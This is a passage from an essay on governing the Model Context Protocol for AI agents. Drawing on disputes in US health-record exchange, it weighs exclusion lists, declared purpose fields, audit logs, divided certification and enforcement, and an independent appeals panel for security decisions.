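| The Agentic AI Foundation | End a company's membership | Stop a company from using MCP |
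| A regulator or court | Demand evidence, impose fines and order deletion | Act quickly, or easily reach an operator abroad |

No party in the table can both investigate the operator and exclude it everywhere. The accounting company would probably notice first, if anyone did, but it has no formal way to warn others.

Servers could share a list of excluded clients. Client ID metadata documents would make this practical because they identify a client by the same web address on every server. But an excluded client could buy a new domain for a few dollars, so the list would also have to cover owners, as Carequality's bars do, and someone would have to verify who the owners are. A shared list could also harm honest companies if a competitor could add names to it, so it would need rules on evidence and a quick appeal.

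Investigators would need better records than most agent systems keep. Surapani and colleagues argue that every important action should be traceable to a person, checkable against what that person delegated, and contestable afterwards. Tracing the tax assistant's actions would require logs from the assistant, the MCP server and the authorization server, which may belong to three companies with no duty to share their logs.

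Some warning signs from health exchange won't apply to agent tool protocols. Epic found Particle's 70 to 1 ratio of records read to records created suspicious because clinics that treat patients normally create records as well as read them. Many legitimate agents only read, so their ratio would look worse than Particle's.

MCP's core rules also have no standard field for a client to state its purpose. Such a field would be useful even though a dishonest client could fill it in falsely, as GuardDog did. An operator that had declared "tax preparation" would find it harder to argue later that customers had agreed to the sale of their invoices.

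Slow decisions are also a problem. The plaintiffs say that one of Health Gorilla's clients, RavillaMed, took 10,000 records from Epic's customers in October 2025. At that rate, a participant would collect about 64,000 more before a decision if the dispute lasted as long as Particle's. A network could limit this by suspending access on strong evidence and reviewing the suspension within days. Someone other than the accuser should make both decisions, especially if the accuser and the accused compete.

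Open protocols, including FHIR, can't easily do any of this because they have no members who have agreed to obey anyone. The record networks have rules about purpose of use because they are separate organisations built on shared standards, and participants sign contracts before they connect. Agents that handle health records or payments could have similar networks, while servers that search public documentation could stay open to everyone.

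### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who corrects the text | Who can remove a dishonest participant | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor maintainers | The vendor | The vendor, from its own products only | Quick decisions | The vendor can favour its own products |
| Foundation | Maintainers | Nobody, outside its own membership | No single company owns the standard | Those who pay most hold most of the seats |
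| Formal standards body | Working groups and voters | Nobody, outside its own membership | Appeals to people who didn't write the text | Changes can take years |
| Separate owners for text, certification and enforcement | The steward | A network or regulator | Nobody has to judge their own work | Complaints can fall between the bodies |

Vendor maintainers ran MCP at first, which probably suited a new protocol that needed frequent corrections. Its transfer to a foundation changed who owns it more than who makes decisions about it. Moving it to a formal standards body would add a proper appeals process, but it could slow security fixes and wouldn't give anyone the power to deal with the dishonest tax assistant.

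Dividing responsibility for the standard among separate organisations seems the best choice for agents that handle sensitive data. MCP's maintainers could continue to maintain the specification. An organisation with testing experience, such as the OpenID Foundation, could certify products, and each industry's network could set its own conditions for joining and expel members who break them. Regulators would handle only fraud and other serious cases.

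US health exchange already works roughly like this, and its disputes show that when several bodies share authority, the parties can spend months arguing over which body should hear a complaint. The contracts should therefore specify who hears a complaint first, how soon they must decide, and what happens to the participant's access until then.

MCP could add an outside appeal without waiting for any of these networks. The foundation could appoint a small panel to hear objections to security decisions, with no members who work for the maintainers' employers or the platinum members. The panel could require the maintainers to reconsider a decision and publish their reasons, but would not need the power to rewrite the specification. The maintainers would keep technical control, and anyone whose security report they had rejected could appeal to the panel.
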